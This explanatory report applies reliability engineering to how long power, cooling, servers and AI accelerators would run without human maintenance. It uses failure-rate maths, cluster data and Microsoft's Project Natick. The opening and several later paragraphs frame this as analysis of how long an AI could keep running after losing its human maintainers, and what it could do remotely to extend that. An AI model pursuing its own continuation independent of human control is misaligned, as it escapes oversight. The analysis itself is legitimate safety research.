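# How long automated infrastructure keeps running without human maintenance

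## What keeps infrastructure running, and how failure is measured

Software largely controls power grids, data centres and the machines in them, but people still refuel, clean, inspect and repair them by hand. Reliability engineering, the study of how and when equipment fails, is the field for estimating how long this infrastructure would keep working if that labour stopped. The question matters for AI safety because AI runs on the same equipment. An AI system that lost its human maintainers would last only as long as its power, cooling and processors did, unless it were what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, which could keep copying itself if every human died.

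Without human maintenance, some parts of automated infrastructure stop within hours, while others can run for years. How long they run also depends heavily on which human work stops and whether anything replaces it.

### Operation, maintenance and resupply

Operation means making minute-by-minute decisions, such as matching a power station's output to demand, opening a circuit breaker or moving a computing job off an overheating server. Maintenance covers inspection, cleaning, repair and replacement. Resupply brings in fuel, water and spare parts. Software already does much of the operation but far less of the maintenance and resupply, because those involve moving physical things.

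*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) assigns each job on a proposed one-megawatt computing cluster in orbit to software, robots or people. Software monitors the sensors, moves workloads and reroutes the network. Robots swap standard computing cartridges. A stuck connector, a bent latch or a leak of unknown origin calls for several robots with special tools, and for a visiting astronaut if they fail. Even without a resident crew, the reference design needs about 400 physical operations a year, roughly 70 of them because a part has failed or reached the end of its life and the rest as planned upgrades. It stocks spares on the assumption that resupply takes six months. These are planning figures rather than flight records.

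Such a cluster would be in unattended operation, meaning that nobody is on site, though people elsewhere may still monitor, control and resupply it. Abandonment is a much harsher condition in which nobody operates, repairs or resupplies it.

This report distinguishes three cases. In the first, people abandon the infrastructure and the existing automated controllers keep running on the settings they left. In the second, an AI without robots can operate networked equipment but do little else, because it controls no machines capable of general repair work. In the third, an AI has some human help, which restores part of the maintenance and resupply, within the limits of the helpers' skills, parts and transport.

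### Failure rates, lifetimes and survival

The failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of failures per item per unit of time. The mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average time until an item fails. When the failure rate is constant, the MTTF is 1/λ, so a pump with an MTTF of five years has a failure rate of 0.2 a year. Operators of large fleets often prefer the annualised failure rate, which is the number of failures per year divided by the number of items in service, given as a percentage. If a crew replaces every failed pump in a fleet of 100 such pumps, it will see about 20 failures a year, an annualised failure rate of 20 per cent.

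With a constant failure rate, the probability that an item is still working at time t is

S(t) = exp(−λt)

Under this formula, only 37 per cent of the pumps reach their five-year MTTF, so reading the MTTF as a lifespan overstates how long a typical pump lasts. NIST's *Exponential*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the median life as 0.693/λ, which is about three and a half years for these pumps. In an abandoned fleet of 100 pumps, about 18 would fail in the first year and 15 in the second. The yearly count falls because fewer pumps are left to fail, while the survivors' reliability stays the same.

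The constant rate is itself an approximation. New equipment often fails early, from manufacturing defects or bad installation. A long period of roughly random failures follows, and then wear-out, when the rate climbs. Engineers call the resulting shape the bathtub curve, and NIST recommends the exponential formula for its flat middle. Turyshev writes the whole curve as a sum:

h(t) = h₀·exp(−t/τ₀) + h_r + h_w·(t/T_w)^k

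Here h(t) is the failure rate at age t. The h₀ term describes early failures, which decline over a time τ₀, h_r is the constant rate of random failures, and the h_w term grows with age as parts wear out. A single MTTF describes the equipment well only while h_r dominates. That period is longer for electrical devices than for mechanical ones, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560*, a technical letter on ageing equipment, so the simple formula fits circuit boards better than pumps and fans.

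This is why a manufacturer can quote an MTTF of 57 years for a product that wears out in ten. The figure comes from the failure rate in the flat stretch, not from running the product for 57 years. Maintenance hides the discrepancy because crews replace bearings, filters and batteries before their failure rate climbs. After abandonment, any part that doesn't fail randomly first will wear out.

### Chains of necessary parts

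A server needs electricity, cooling, a network and its own components all at once. Engineers call such an arrangement a series system, meaning that it works only if every part works. If the parts fail independently at constant rates, the chance that all of them are still running is the product of their separate chances:

S(t) = exp(−λ₁t) × exp(−λ₂t) × … = exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)t)

The failure rates simply add. Five necessary parts, each with an MTTF of ten years, make a chain with an MTTF of two.

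A site therefore lasts about as long as the shortest-lived thing it needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site needs chips with an MTTF of 20 years, a pump with an MTTF of five years, and a power supply that trips (shuts down automatically to protect equipment) once a month on average and stays off until somebody resets it. The rates are 0.05, 0.2 and 12 a year, so the site runs for about 30 days on average. Chips that never failed would add only about three hours. Supplies that run out set a fixed limit. If the site depends on a generator with three days of fuel and no delivery comes, it stops after three days, however reliable its other parts are.

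Redundancy, which means having more units than the task needs, makes a system less likely to fail. *Reliability Theory*, a set of course notes from the University of Houston–Clear Lake, treats the series system, which needs all n units to work, and the parallel system, which needs only one, as the two extremes. Real installations often lie between them and need, for example, two units out of three.

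### Two pumps, with and without repair

If two of the five-year pumps do a job that needs only one, the job stops only when both are down. *Reliability Calculation of a Parallel Redundant System* (Li, 2016) derives the average time until that happens, with and without repair.

Without repair the sum is short. Two working pumps produce a first failure at a rate of 2λ, so on average it comes after 2.5 years. The survivor then lasts another five. The pair lasts

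1/(2λ) + 1/λ = 1.5/λ = 7.5 years

The second pump adds half a pump's life. Each further spare adds less: a third pump adds 1/(3λ), or 20 months, and ten pumps on the same job would last 14.6 years on average. Redundancy can even shorten the time to failure. If the job needs two pumps out of three, the average time to failure without repair is 1/(3λ) + 1/(2λ), or 4.2 years, which is shorter than the average life of one pump doing a job on its own.

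Unrepaired redundancy helps early on. After one year, the chance that both pumps in the original pair have failed is about 3 per cent, against 18 per cent for a single pump, but after ten years three pairs in four have failed. The pair's failure rate is not constant, so its MTTF is not the reciprocal of that rate. PTC's *System MTTF and Failure Rates with No Maintenance*, a help page from an engineering-software company, explains this for pairs of this kind.

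Now add a crew that restores a failed pump in three days on average. The repair rate, written μ, is 365/3, or about 122 a year. Call the average time remaining T₂ when both pumps work and T₁ when one does. Then

T₂ = 1/(2λ) + T₁

T₁ = 1/(λ + μ) + [μ/(λ + μ)]·T₂

The fraction μ/(λ + μ) is the chance that the crew finishes before the surviving pump fails. Solving the two equations gives Li's formula:

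T₂ = (3λ + μ)/(2λ²) ≈ 1,500 years

The remaining pump now has to run for only three days instead of indefinitely, and the chance that it fails in that time is about 1 in 600. One of the pumps fails every two and a half years or so, which means that both would be down at once about every 1,500 years on average. The crew would carry out some 600 repairs over that time. Since the pumps are the same as before, the long service comes from these repairs. The calculation assumes that failure rates stay constant for centuries and that every repair is perfect, so it is not a forecast for any actual pair of pumps.

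Other published figures also reflect both the equipment and the crew that repairs it. Availability, the long-run fraction of time that a repairable item works, is μ/(λ + μ) in Turyshev's notation, which comes to 99.8 per cent for one of these pumps. Without repairs, μ is zero and so is long-run availability. Turyshev's repair time includes detecting the fault, waiting for a free robot, doing the repair, testing the new part and, if the store is empty, waiting for the next delivery. Losing resupply therefore impairs maintenance too once the spares run out, because even a skilled technician can then do little about a broken pump.

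Redundancy depends on detecting failures, which usually gets less attention than it deserves. In PTC's *System MTTF and Failure Rates with Maintenance*, crews find failures only at regular inspections, and the life of a redundant pair grows steeply as inspections become more frequent. Li discusses a pair of cooling fans in which the healthy fan takes over only if the system detects and isolates the fault in the other. If the system misses the fault, cooling fails even though one fan still works. Software alone can detect faults and switch units, so this is the part of a repaired pair's advantage that an AI without robots has the best chance of keeping. It could not replace the failed unit afterwards, so the system would remain without a backup.

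### Common-cause failure

Li's derivation assumes that the two pumps never fail at the same moment. In practice, they may fail together because they draw dirty water from the same pipe, stand in the same hot room or share a manufacturing defect. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several supposedly independent units at once.

The nuclear industry has measured most carefully how often a shared cause disables redundant equipment. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), a report by Idaho National Laboratory for the US nuclear regulator, estimates that when something in a redundant pair fails, a shared cause disables both members about 2% of the time, based on operating experience from 1997 to 2015. The estimate from 1991–2005 data was 4%.

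Two per cent sounds harmless. But the pumps produce roughly 0.4 failure events a year between them, and 2 per cent of that is one double failure every 125 years or so, however fast the crew works. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Markov Methods*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, show how to build this into a repair model: split each unit's failure rate into an independent part (1 − β)λ and a shared part βλ. For the pair of pumps, the average time until both are down becomes

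[μ + (3 − 2β)λ] / [βλμ + (2 − β)λ²]

When β is zero, this reduces to Li's formula. If 2 per cent of failure events are double failures, β is about 4 per cent, because each double failure counts against both pumps. The table gives the results for several repair times.

| Average repair time | Independent failures only | 2% of failure events take both pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | about 1,500 years | about 120 years |
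| 30 days | 160 years | 73 years |
| 1 year | 20 years | 18 years |
| No repair | 7.5 years | 7.5 years |

Shared causes remove more than nine-tenths of the life that quick repair had seemed to provide. They make little difference to the unrepaired pair, which would lose both pumps within a few years anyway. The 120-year average is a rough figure. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, cite a shared-cause proportion of about 1 per cent for motor-driven pumps that fail to start, which would raise the average to about 200 years. The older figure of 4 per cent would lower it to about 60. Shared-cause failures across US nuclear plants fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues warn that the shortage of data makes these proportions increasingly hard to estimate.

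Even the 2 per cent does not apply to an abandoned site. Rasmuson, Mosleh and Wierman (2008), in *Some Component Insights from Analyzing NRC's Common-Cause Failure Database*, examined 308 common-cause events in motor-driven pumps between 1980 and 2005. In 70 of them, every affected pump failed completely. Surveillance was the most common way of preventing such events across the four types of component they studied, and they credit regulation and maintenance programmes with reducing the number. However, shared maintenance was also one of the main links between failures, along with shared design, because one wrong procedure or careless technician can damage every pump in the room. An abandoned site would be free of those errors, but Rasmuson and colleagues also list cases in which several components fail because maintenance came too late, and an abandoned site would get no maintenance at all.

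Heat, dirt and weather probably matter more. Ma and colleagues estimate that 3.5 per cent of environmentally caused failures to start disabled both pumps in a pair, about three times the share for all causes together. Those pumps were in plants where people clean the intakes and repair the ventilation. The ordinary failure rates, industry averages that Gentillon, Rasmuson and Atwood compiled for the US regulator, also come from working nuclear plants, which regularly take equipment out of service for testing and maintenance.

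Common-cause statistics also leave out dependencies that engineers expect to model separately, such as two generators drawing on one fuel tank. At an abandoned site, that tank is certain to run dry, stopping both generators together.

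## How fast servers, disks and AI chips fail when nothing is replaced

Even if an abandoned site kept its power and cooling, its computers would fail a few at a time. The best evidence on how quickly comes from companies and universities that run large numbers of AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) made by Nvidia. A typical server holds eight accelerators, along with ordinary processors, memory, disks, network cards, power supplies and fans. All of these fleets have repair crews, and most of the studies count stopped jobs rather than dead parts, so they don't directly show how long the hardware would last without repairs.

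### Stopped jobs and broken machines

Meta's training run for the language model Llama 3 405B is the most familiar example. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of failures during AI training, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or one about every three hours. Divided among the chips, that comes to

419 / (16,384 × 54/365) ≈ 0.17 interruptions per chip per year

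Training jobs of this size usually run in lockstep, so when one chip drops out, the rest have to wait. This makes the job a series system, in which the chips' failure rates add. At the same rate per chip, a job on 100,000 chips would have about 17,000 interruptions a year, or about one every half hour. The rate includes interruptions from all causes, including software bugs and chips that work normally after a restart, so it is not the chance that a chip dies within a year.

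Failure rates on other Meta clusters are comparable. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 server-days for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months on two clusters of A100 chips, the generation before the H100. It counts a failure when a job on more than 128 GPUs ended because a server stopped responding, or because a critical health check failed at about the same time. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller one had 2.34.

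The table converts all of these to a common basis, assuming eight chips per server.

| Cluster | Interruptions per chip per year | Average time between stops for a lockstep job on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run, up to 16,384 H100s | 0.17 | 30 minutes |
| Larger research cluster, 16,000 A100s | 0.30 | 18 minutes |
| Smaller research cluster, 8,000 A100s | 0.11 | 49 minutes |
| Recurring job, about 32,000 GPUs | 0.11 | 50 minutes |

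The highest rate is nearly three times the lowest, even though one company ran all four. Rates also varied within a single cluster. Kokolis and colleagues saw between 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days on the larger one, where a driver bug, a new health check and a few servers with bad network links each temporarily raised the rate. Salpekar and colleagues expect a stop every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, much more often than their own 32,000-GPU job implies. A rate from one site is therefore only a rough guide to another.

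The stops that matter for an abandoned site are those that would need a person to fix. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that require a reset, a repair or a replacement. It cites two very different estimates of the share of failures resolved by restarting on the same hardware. The share was 22.7 per cent across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73 per cent in a study of 256 GPUs.

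Not all of the remaining failures need a technician, because software can order a reset. On Vela, an IBM cluster, the most frequent fault was a slowdown in the PCIe link, which connects a GPU to the rest of its server. Gershon, Seelam and colleagues found that a reset fixed it at least 95 per cent of the time (*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development*, 2024). So the ByteDance figure means only that up to 77 per cent of failures needed more than a restart, and the share that needed a technician could be much smaller.

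A person or program still has to order the reset. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory error on Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois, that persisted for 17 days because no monitoring triggered a reset. On Meta's research clusters, the scheduler takes a server out of service when it fails a health check and doesn't return it until it passes every check. That is sensible when a crew is available to make repairs, but if the existing controllers kept running on those settings after abandonment, they would steadily remove servers that could still do some work.

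Some faults are also hard to find. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors, including silent data corruption, to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. This work was mostly diagnosis, so an AI without robots could in principle do it and then stop using the faulty servers.

### Accelerators and their memory

IBM's figures are closer to a count of broken machines. Gershon and colleagues classed a fault as a clear hardware failure when it crashed a whole server. On Vela, whose servers each hold eight A100s, an average of about 2 per cent of servers crashed each month over two years, and as many as 5 per cent in the worst case. The main cause was failure of the board that holds the GPUs, followed by failure of the links and switches between the GPUs. In most of these cases the vendor had to fix or replace the equipment. IBM's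 own staff could replace failed memory modules, which got servers back into use sooner.

Meta's more recent data show which parts stop a job most often. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions by component. Combining their counts with their overall rate gives about 840 interruptions per 1,000 servers per year, of which the main hardware categories are these:

| Component | Interruptions per 1,000 servers per year |
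|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 190 |
| Devices on the PCIe link | 150 |
| GPU processors | 62 |
| Network switches and cables | 45 |
| Solid-state drives | 37 |
| Main memory | 2 or 3 |
| Cooling equipment | 2 or 3 |

Much of the rest came from software, communication timeouts and reboots. Maintenance itself accounted for 6 per cent, which would disappear if the infrastructure were abandoned.

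Memory tops this list, yet Cui and colleagues found GPU memory on Delta more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware. Delta has 1,168 GPUs, and the data cover 855 days ending in May 2024. Part of the disagreement comes from the generation of chip. Cui and colleagues' main results are for A40s and A100s, and Kim and colleagues cite a study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on H100s as on A100s, possibly because the newer chips carry more memory. That is too little to explain a thirtyfold difference. Most of it probably comes from what each study counted. Cui and colleagues counted error messages in system logs, treating a burst of identical messages as one error, whereas Salpekar and colleagues counted stopped jobs.

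We can't tell from either count how many chips died. A modern GPU can often keep working after a memory fault by swapping the faulty row of cells for a spare row. As with the pair of pumps, this redundancy shrinks with each unrepaired fault. Once the spares in that part of the memory run out, the swap fails, and Delta's engineers replace GPUs that repeatedly report this failure.

The co-processor that handles some of the GPU's control tasks was the most vulnerable component on Delta. More than 99 per cent of its errors left the GPU unusable, and recovery required rebooting the server. In one case recovery took 23 hours, including the wait for other jobs to finish. Anyone who couldn't reboot the server would mistake such an error for a dead GPU, so remote control of power and restarts is quite valuable at a site with no staff.

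### Disks, networks, power supplies and fans

The evidence on disks is more direct because it comes from counts of failed drives. Backblaze (2026), a cloud storage company, reports an annualised failure rate of 1.36 per cent for 2025 across 344,196 hard drives of 30 models, and 1.13 per cent in the last quarter. The lifetime rate for its drives has stayed near 1.30 per cent for several quarters.

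At a constant failure rate of 1.36 per cent a year, 93 per cent of an abandoned set of drives would still work after five years and 87 per cent after ten. The rate would probably rise, though, because a hard drive has a motor and moving heads that wear out. Backblaze's fleet-wide rate can stay flat despite this wear because the company keeps adding new drives.

Data can survive the loss of some drives. Suppose a storage system spreads each file over a group of 20 drives and can rebuild it from any 17. With no repair at all, about 4 per cent of these groups would have lost four or more drives, and therefore data, after five years, and 24 per cent after ten. Software could postpone these losses by rebuilding the missing data on other drives until free space ran out.

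Solid-state drives store data in flash cells, which wear out as they are rewritten. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (Meza, 2018) followed most of the solid-state drives in Facebook's data centres over nearly four years. Failures rose at first as weak cells showed up, fell as the drives stopped using those cells, and rose again near the end of life. Meza also found that older servers usually had more memory failures than newer ones with similar memory chips and processors. A bug in the drives' firmware, the software built into them, can make many drives fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. In Meta's recent job, a firmware bug put a growing number of drives into read-only mode.

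Individual network links appear to be much more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production figures from Alibaba, where each month 0.057 per cent of the links between a server's network card and its nearest switch failed, and 0.051 per cent of those switches crashed or had critical errors. If the link failure rate stayed constant, the mean time to failure would be about 146 years per link. A cluster with 100,000 of these links would have a failure about every 13 hours.

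Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, cite an estimate that a 100,000-GPU job would stop within half an hour even if each link had a mean time to failure of five years. The arithmetic is right, but the five years is an assumption, and it implies a failure rate about 30 times what Alibaba measured. Both figures are for whole links, so they don't give separate rates for optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light and back.

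Parts can also slow down without failing. Ferrero and colleagues mention overheating, network card errors and the gradual decay of optical links as causes. During an IBM training job on 768 GPUs, a faulty power card made one server cut its GPUs from about 400 watts each to 150 to protect the healthy supply. The whole job ran almost three times slower until engineers removed that server. An abandoned server in that condition would keep working at reduced speed, with no backup if the healthy supply failed.

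There is little evidence on power supplies and fans. Meta's list has no separate category for power supplies, and cooling equipment caused only two of the 678 interruptions. Fans could still matter after abandonment, because they are mechanical parts that crews can currently replace before they wear out, and a server that loses its airflow may slow down or shut off even if its electronics are intact.

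### A fleet that shrinks

Operators can leave broken servers where they are and move the work to the survivors, an approach called fail-in-place. IBM's crash rates give a first estimate of how quickly a fleet would shrink. If a fraction p of the working servers fails each month and nobody repairs any, the share left after m months is

S(m) = (1 − p)^m

| Time without repair | 2% fail each month | 5% fail each month |
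|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 78% | 54% |
| 2 years | 62% | 29% |
| 5 years | 30% | 5% |

The first column uses IBM's average. The second assumes that IBM's worst case repeats every month, which is very pessimistic. Some later papers don't distinguish the average from the worst case. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, gives the IBM figure as 2–5 per cent of servers each month, which makes 5 per cent sound routine.

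Even the 2 per cent column may be too pessimistic for the first few years. Some crashed servers would run again after a restart, and the formula treats every server as equally likely to fail. *AIReSim* (2026), which presents a simulator for AI clusters, cites studies in which failures with a persistent underlying cause were orders of magnitude more common than random ones. If a minority of bad servers causes most of the crashes, an unrepaired fleet loses those servers early and then declines more slowly.

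A made-up example illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose one server in ten has an 11 per cent chance of failing each month and the other nine each have a 1 per cent chance. The average is still 2 per cent at the start, but 82 per cent of the fleet survives the first year and 49 per cent survives five years, instead of 30 per cent. In a maintained cluster, the bad servers may be repaired and fail again, which keeps the average up.

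New hardware can produce a similar improvement. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of roughly 1,700 to 2,100 early-life accelerators. The longest time a single job ran before a failure rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July. Better software accounted for at least part of the increase, so it isn't clear how much came from weeding out weak parts. Repairs depended mainly on when the accelerators' outside service provider could do the work.

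Other considerations suggest a faster decline. IBM's crash count leaves out servers that keep running with a dead GPU or a bad link. Its data also cover only two years, which is too short to show much wear-out. The formula assumes that servers fail independently, but a failure in a system they share can stop all of them at once.

Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, and Cui and colleagues attribute none of them to GPU errors. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from power fluctuations during a tornado. Engineers had to restart the system after outages like these. Excluding the two caused by maintenance, an outage occurred about every 140 days. On IBM's average, about 91 per cent of servers would still work after 140 days, so an abandoned cluster might well stop because nobody restarted it, long before it ran out of working chips.

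Automated fault handling has not removed the need for repairs. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI training platform that detects and responds to many of its own faults. The platform still generated 72,550 repair tickets in four years, or about 50 a day. Tickets for faults confined to one layer of the system, such as the hardware or the firmware, took an average of 5.5 days to resolve, and those for faults that spread across all four layers took 36.5 days. The failure rate cannot be calculated without the number of servers, but the tickets give some idea of how much repair work would stop without human maintenance. Direct tests of fleets without repair are rare. The best known is Project Natick, Microsoft's sealed underwater data centre.

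### One large job or many small ones

How long a shrinking fleet remains useful depends on how many machines each job needs. If 1,000 servers failed permanently at IBM's average rate, about 20 would be lost in the first month. A job that needs all 1,000 working in lockstep would lose its first server after about a day and a half and could never run at full size again. A job that needs 900 would have 100 spares and would run short after about five months. IBM keeps roughly this proportion of its servers in reserve, but it also refills that reserve by repairing old servers and adding new ones.

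If each server runs its own small job instead, about 785 of the 1,000 jobs are still running after a year, because each failure stops only the job on that server.

How many jobs of intermediate size can keep running depends largely on the software that assigns servers to them. Suppose each job needs ten servers. If the groups are fixed, a group survives the year only if all ten of its servers do, which has a probability of 0.785^10, or 9 per cent. With the same hardware failures, software that can regroup the 785 surviving servers can keep 78 of the original 100 groups running.

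Operators are already building systems that behave more like the second case. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a lockstep job on 100,000 GPUs loses ten minutes out of every 18 when it has to restart as a whole, leaving only 44 per cent of its time for useful training. They split the job into replicas of several thousand GPUs each, so that only the replica with the failed server restarts. This shortens the stall to three minutes and raises useful time to 80 per cent. The failed replica is still normally meant to rejoin, but losing one for good would reduce throughput without ending the job.

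Running a finished model, known as inference, is easier to divide up than training, but a single copy of a large model may still need many servers. Li and colleagues cite a minimum of 320 GPUs, or 40 servers with eight GPUs each, for one stage of a deployment of the large language model DeepSeek V3. They designed their recovery system for Huawei's cloud assuming that a failed accelerator may never come back. The system moves active requests to other accelerators, rebuilds the communication links without the failed one and continues. This takes about 10 seconds, compared with 83 for a full restart of the service.

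A hardware failure can also erase some of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. DeepSeek V3 consists partly of many "experts", sub-networks of which only a few handle any given piece of text. If an accelerator fails and no other accelerator has a copy of its experts, the system can reload them from disk onto a different accelerator or run without them. Li and colleagues found that losing one thirty-second of the experts had little effect on the model's accuracy. Their method handles one failed accelerator at a time and does not cover network partitions or the loss of several servers at once.

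By the same calculation, 1,000 servers could support 25 groups of 40 at first, 19 after a year and one after 13 years. The last figure is not a reliable forecast, because it extrapolates two years of crash data to 13 and assumes that the network, storage and power equipment last as long. Still, it suggests that inference on a fleet with plenty of surplus hardware would not stop for lack of chips within the first few years.

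### How long a chip lasts

People often say that data-centre chips last five to seven years, while others say decades, and similar failure data can seem to support both claims. Dividing one by the Llama 3 rate of 0.17 interruptions per chip per year gives an apparent lifetime of 5.8 years, but this counts every interruption, including those caused by software bugs, as a dead chip.

IBM's average crash rate gives a mean time to failure (MTTF) of about four years for a server. If each crash were caused by just one of the server's eight chips, the MTTF for a chip would be 33 years. In Meta's more recent data, faults in the GPU or its memory accounted for 214 of the 678 interruptions. That is about 0.033 faults per chip per year, or an MTTF of about 30 years. Many of those chips probably worked again after a reset, so the rate of permanent failures should be lower.

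None of the accelerator studies above covers more than about four years, so these long figures have the same weakness as the 57-year MTTF for a product that wears out in ten years. They are strong evidence that random failures alone don't cause most chips to fail by year five, but they don't show whether wear-out begins in year eight or year 25.

Wear-out has physical causes. Heat and voltage gradually degrade a chip's transistors and insulation, and the current in its tiny metal wires slowly pushes atoms out of place until a wire breaks or touches its neighbour. Engineers usually describe the last process, called electromigration, with Black's equation:

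MTTF = A · J^(−n) · exp(E/kT)

J is the current density, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and A, n and E depend on the materials. Higher current density or temperature shortens the lifetime, so derating can extend it. The Meta research clusters loosely fit this pattern. Staff swapped GPUs about three times as often on the larger cluster as on the smaller one, and Kokolis and colleagues suggest that heavier workloads may be the reason.

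The chip may also outlast the hardware around it. On Vela, the board that holds the GPUs was the main source of server crashes. When a board fails, several of its eight chips may still work, but at an abandoned site nobody can move them to another board. A chip's useful life there is therefore closer to the life of its server than to how long the chip itself could last.

The five-to-seven-year figure makes more sense as an estimate of when operators replace chips than of when chips fail. A company with limited power and floor space will often retire a working server because a newer one does more computing per watt. This economic reason would not apply at a site that received no new servers. Retiring working servers also limits the evidence on how long chips last, because a chip removed in working order after six years is known only to have a lifetime of at least six years.

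A chip stored without power avoids the damage caused by current and operating heat, but moisture can still corrode its contacts, and the flash memory in its server slowly loses its charge. The accelerator studies followed machines in service, so they offer almost no evidence on how well servers last when switched off.

Software could make a site's supply of servers last longer by keeping some of them turned off. Suppose a site has 1,000 servers and needs 500. If all of them run and fail at IBM's average rate, fewer than 500 are left after just under three years. If only 500 run at a time and the rest stay off as replacements, the supply lasts about four years, provided that the stored servers don't deteriorate and that they start when needed.

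## Computers sealed up or sent away without repair

Project Natick is the closest thing to a direct test of running a fleet of servers without repair. Microsoft sealed more than 800 ordinary servers in a steel capsule and left them on the seabed for two years, and very few failed. The capsule ran unattended but was not abandoned, since people on shore supplied its electricity, managed its network link and monitored its machines.

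### Two capsules on the seabed

Microsoft started with a prototype, the *Leona Philpot*, which sat on the seabed about a kilometre off the Pacific coast of the United States from August to November 2015. The team operated it remotely and had to cool a large amount of electronics and cope with biofouling, the growth of marine life on submerged surfaces. The whole capsule used only 7 per cent more electricity than its servers alone. Three months was too short to learn much about how often the servers would fail.

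The second capsule, *Northern Isles*, was full-size, at 12.2 metres long, and held 864 servers in 12 racks and 27.6 petabytes of disk storage. The team lowered it to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, about 36 metres down, on 1 June 2018 and retrieved it on 9 July 2020. Dry nitrogen at atmospheric pressure replaced the air inside. Pipes carried seawater through radiators on the backs of the racks and then returned it to the ocean, a method adapted from submarines, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft*, a 2020 report on the results.

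The capsule got its electricity from the Orkney grid, which draws on local wind, solar, wave and tidal power. It used about 240 kilowatts, or about 280 watts per server. By comparison, the eight GPUs in one of the IBM servers described earlier draw about 3,200 watts during training.

Microsoft planned for up to five years without maintenance, the expected life of the computers. It would then raise the vessel, replace the computers and sink it again, for a total of at least 20 years. More than 18 groups within the company used the servers remotely. The project team tracked the servers' performance, partly with AI software that monitored the equipment for signs of failure.

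The network link needed more attention than the servers. It ran over a leased line to a Microsoft site in London. In 2020, while changing its retrieval plans because of the pandemic, the team realised that the connection would shut down at the end of May and could not be extended. New equipment would have taken two to three months to arrive. According to Microsoft's article on the retrieval, network engineers instead redesigned the link using encryption software on virtual machines, and the servers stayed online until the team lifted the capsule out. The scheduled shutdown could have cut the capsule off even though no part had broken. The solution needed no new hardware, so an AI without robots could in principle have done the same if it had access to the machines at both ends.

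### Six failures at sea and eight on land

The headline result, which appears in Microsoft's *Project Natick*, is that the underwater servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. The counts come from a trade publication. According to DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*, 6 of 855 servers at sea broke in 25 months and eight days, compared with 8 of 135 in a couple of racks at an ordinary data centre. That gives

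6/855 ≈ 0.70%

8/135 ≈ 5.9%

5.9/0.70 ≈ 8.4

Some reports give a different number of failures for the capsule. TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data*, published after the retrieval, says that eight of the 855 servers failed. That would make the ratio 6.3, and Microsoft's one-eighth would be right only if about ten of the land servers had failed. A later article, TechRadar's *Goodbye Natick! Microsoft has given up on one of its coolest projects*, gives six, which is the better-supported number. TechRadar may have mistaken the eight failures on land for the capsule's in the earlier article. It isn't clear why DCD counts 855 servers and Microsoft 864, but the difference changes the ratio by only about 1 per cent.

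With so few failures, chance could have moved the ratio a long way. A standard approximation treats the logarithm of the ratio as normally distributed, with a standard error of

√(1/6 − 1/855 + 1/8 − 1/135) ≈ 0.53

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here means dividing and multiplying the ratio by about 2.8. The servers at sea may therefore have been anywhere from 3 to 24 times as reliable as those on land.

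The difference is hard to dismiss altogether. If both groups had the same true failure rate, the probability of eight or more of the 14 failures occurring among the 135 land servers would be less than one in a thousand. But both calculations assume that servers fail independently, and the land group occupied only a couple of racks, where one local fault could have damaged several machines. If a bad power unit had caused four of the eight land failures, for example, counting those four as one event would reduce the ratio to about 5.

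Natick's servers failed at annual rates of about 0.33 per cent at sea and 2.8 per cent on land. IBM's AI servers, also on land, did much worse, with about 2 per cent crashing each month. The two companies may have counted failures differently, but the gap between their land servers is proportionally about as large as the gap between Natick's sea and land groups. The type of server may therefore matter as much as its location, and a capsule full of AI accelerators might not do nearly as well as Natick did.

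At a failure rate of 0.33 per cent a year, the capsule would have lost about 14 servers over the planned five years. That would be an excellent result for servers that nobody repaired, but Microsoft raised the capsule after two years, before wear had much time to cause failures.

The experiment provides even less evidence about failures of the whole capsule, because it accumulated about 1,800 server-years but only 2.1 capsule-years. Turyshev uses the rule that if nothing fails during E years of exposure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/E. Natick ran to the end without interruption, so the upper limit on the combined rate of leaks, severed cables and other failures that would stop the whole capsule is 3/2.1, or about 1.4 a year. A capsule that failed completely every eight or nine months on average would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of completing the test.

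### Possible causes

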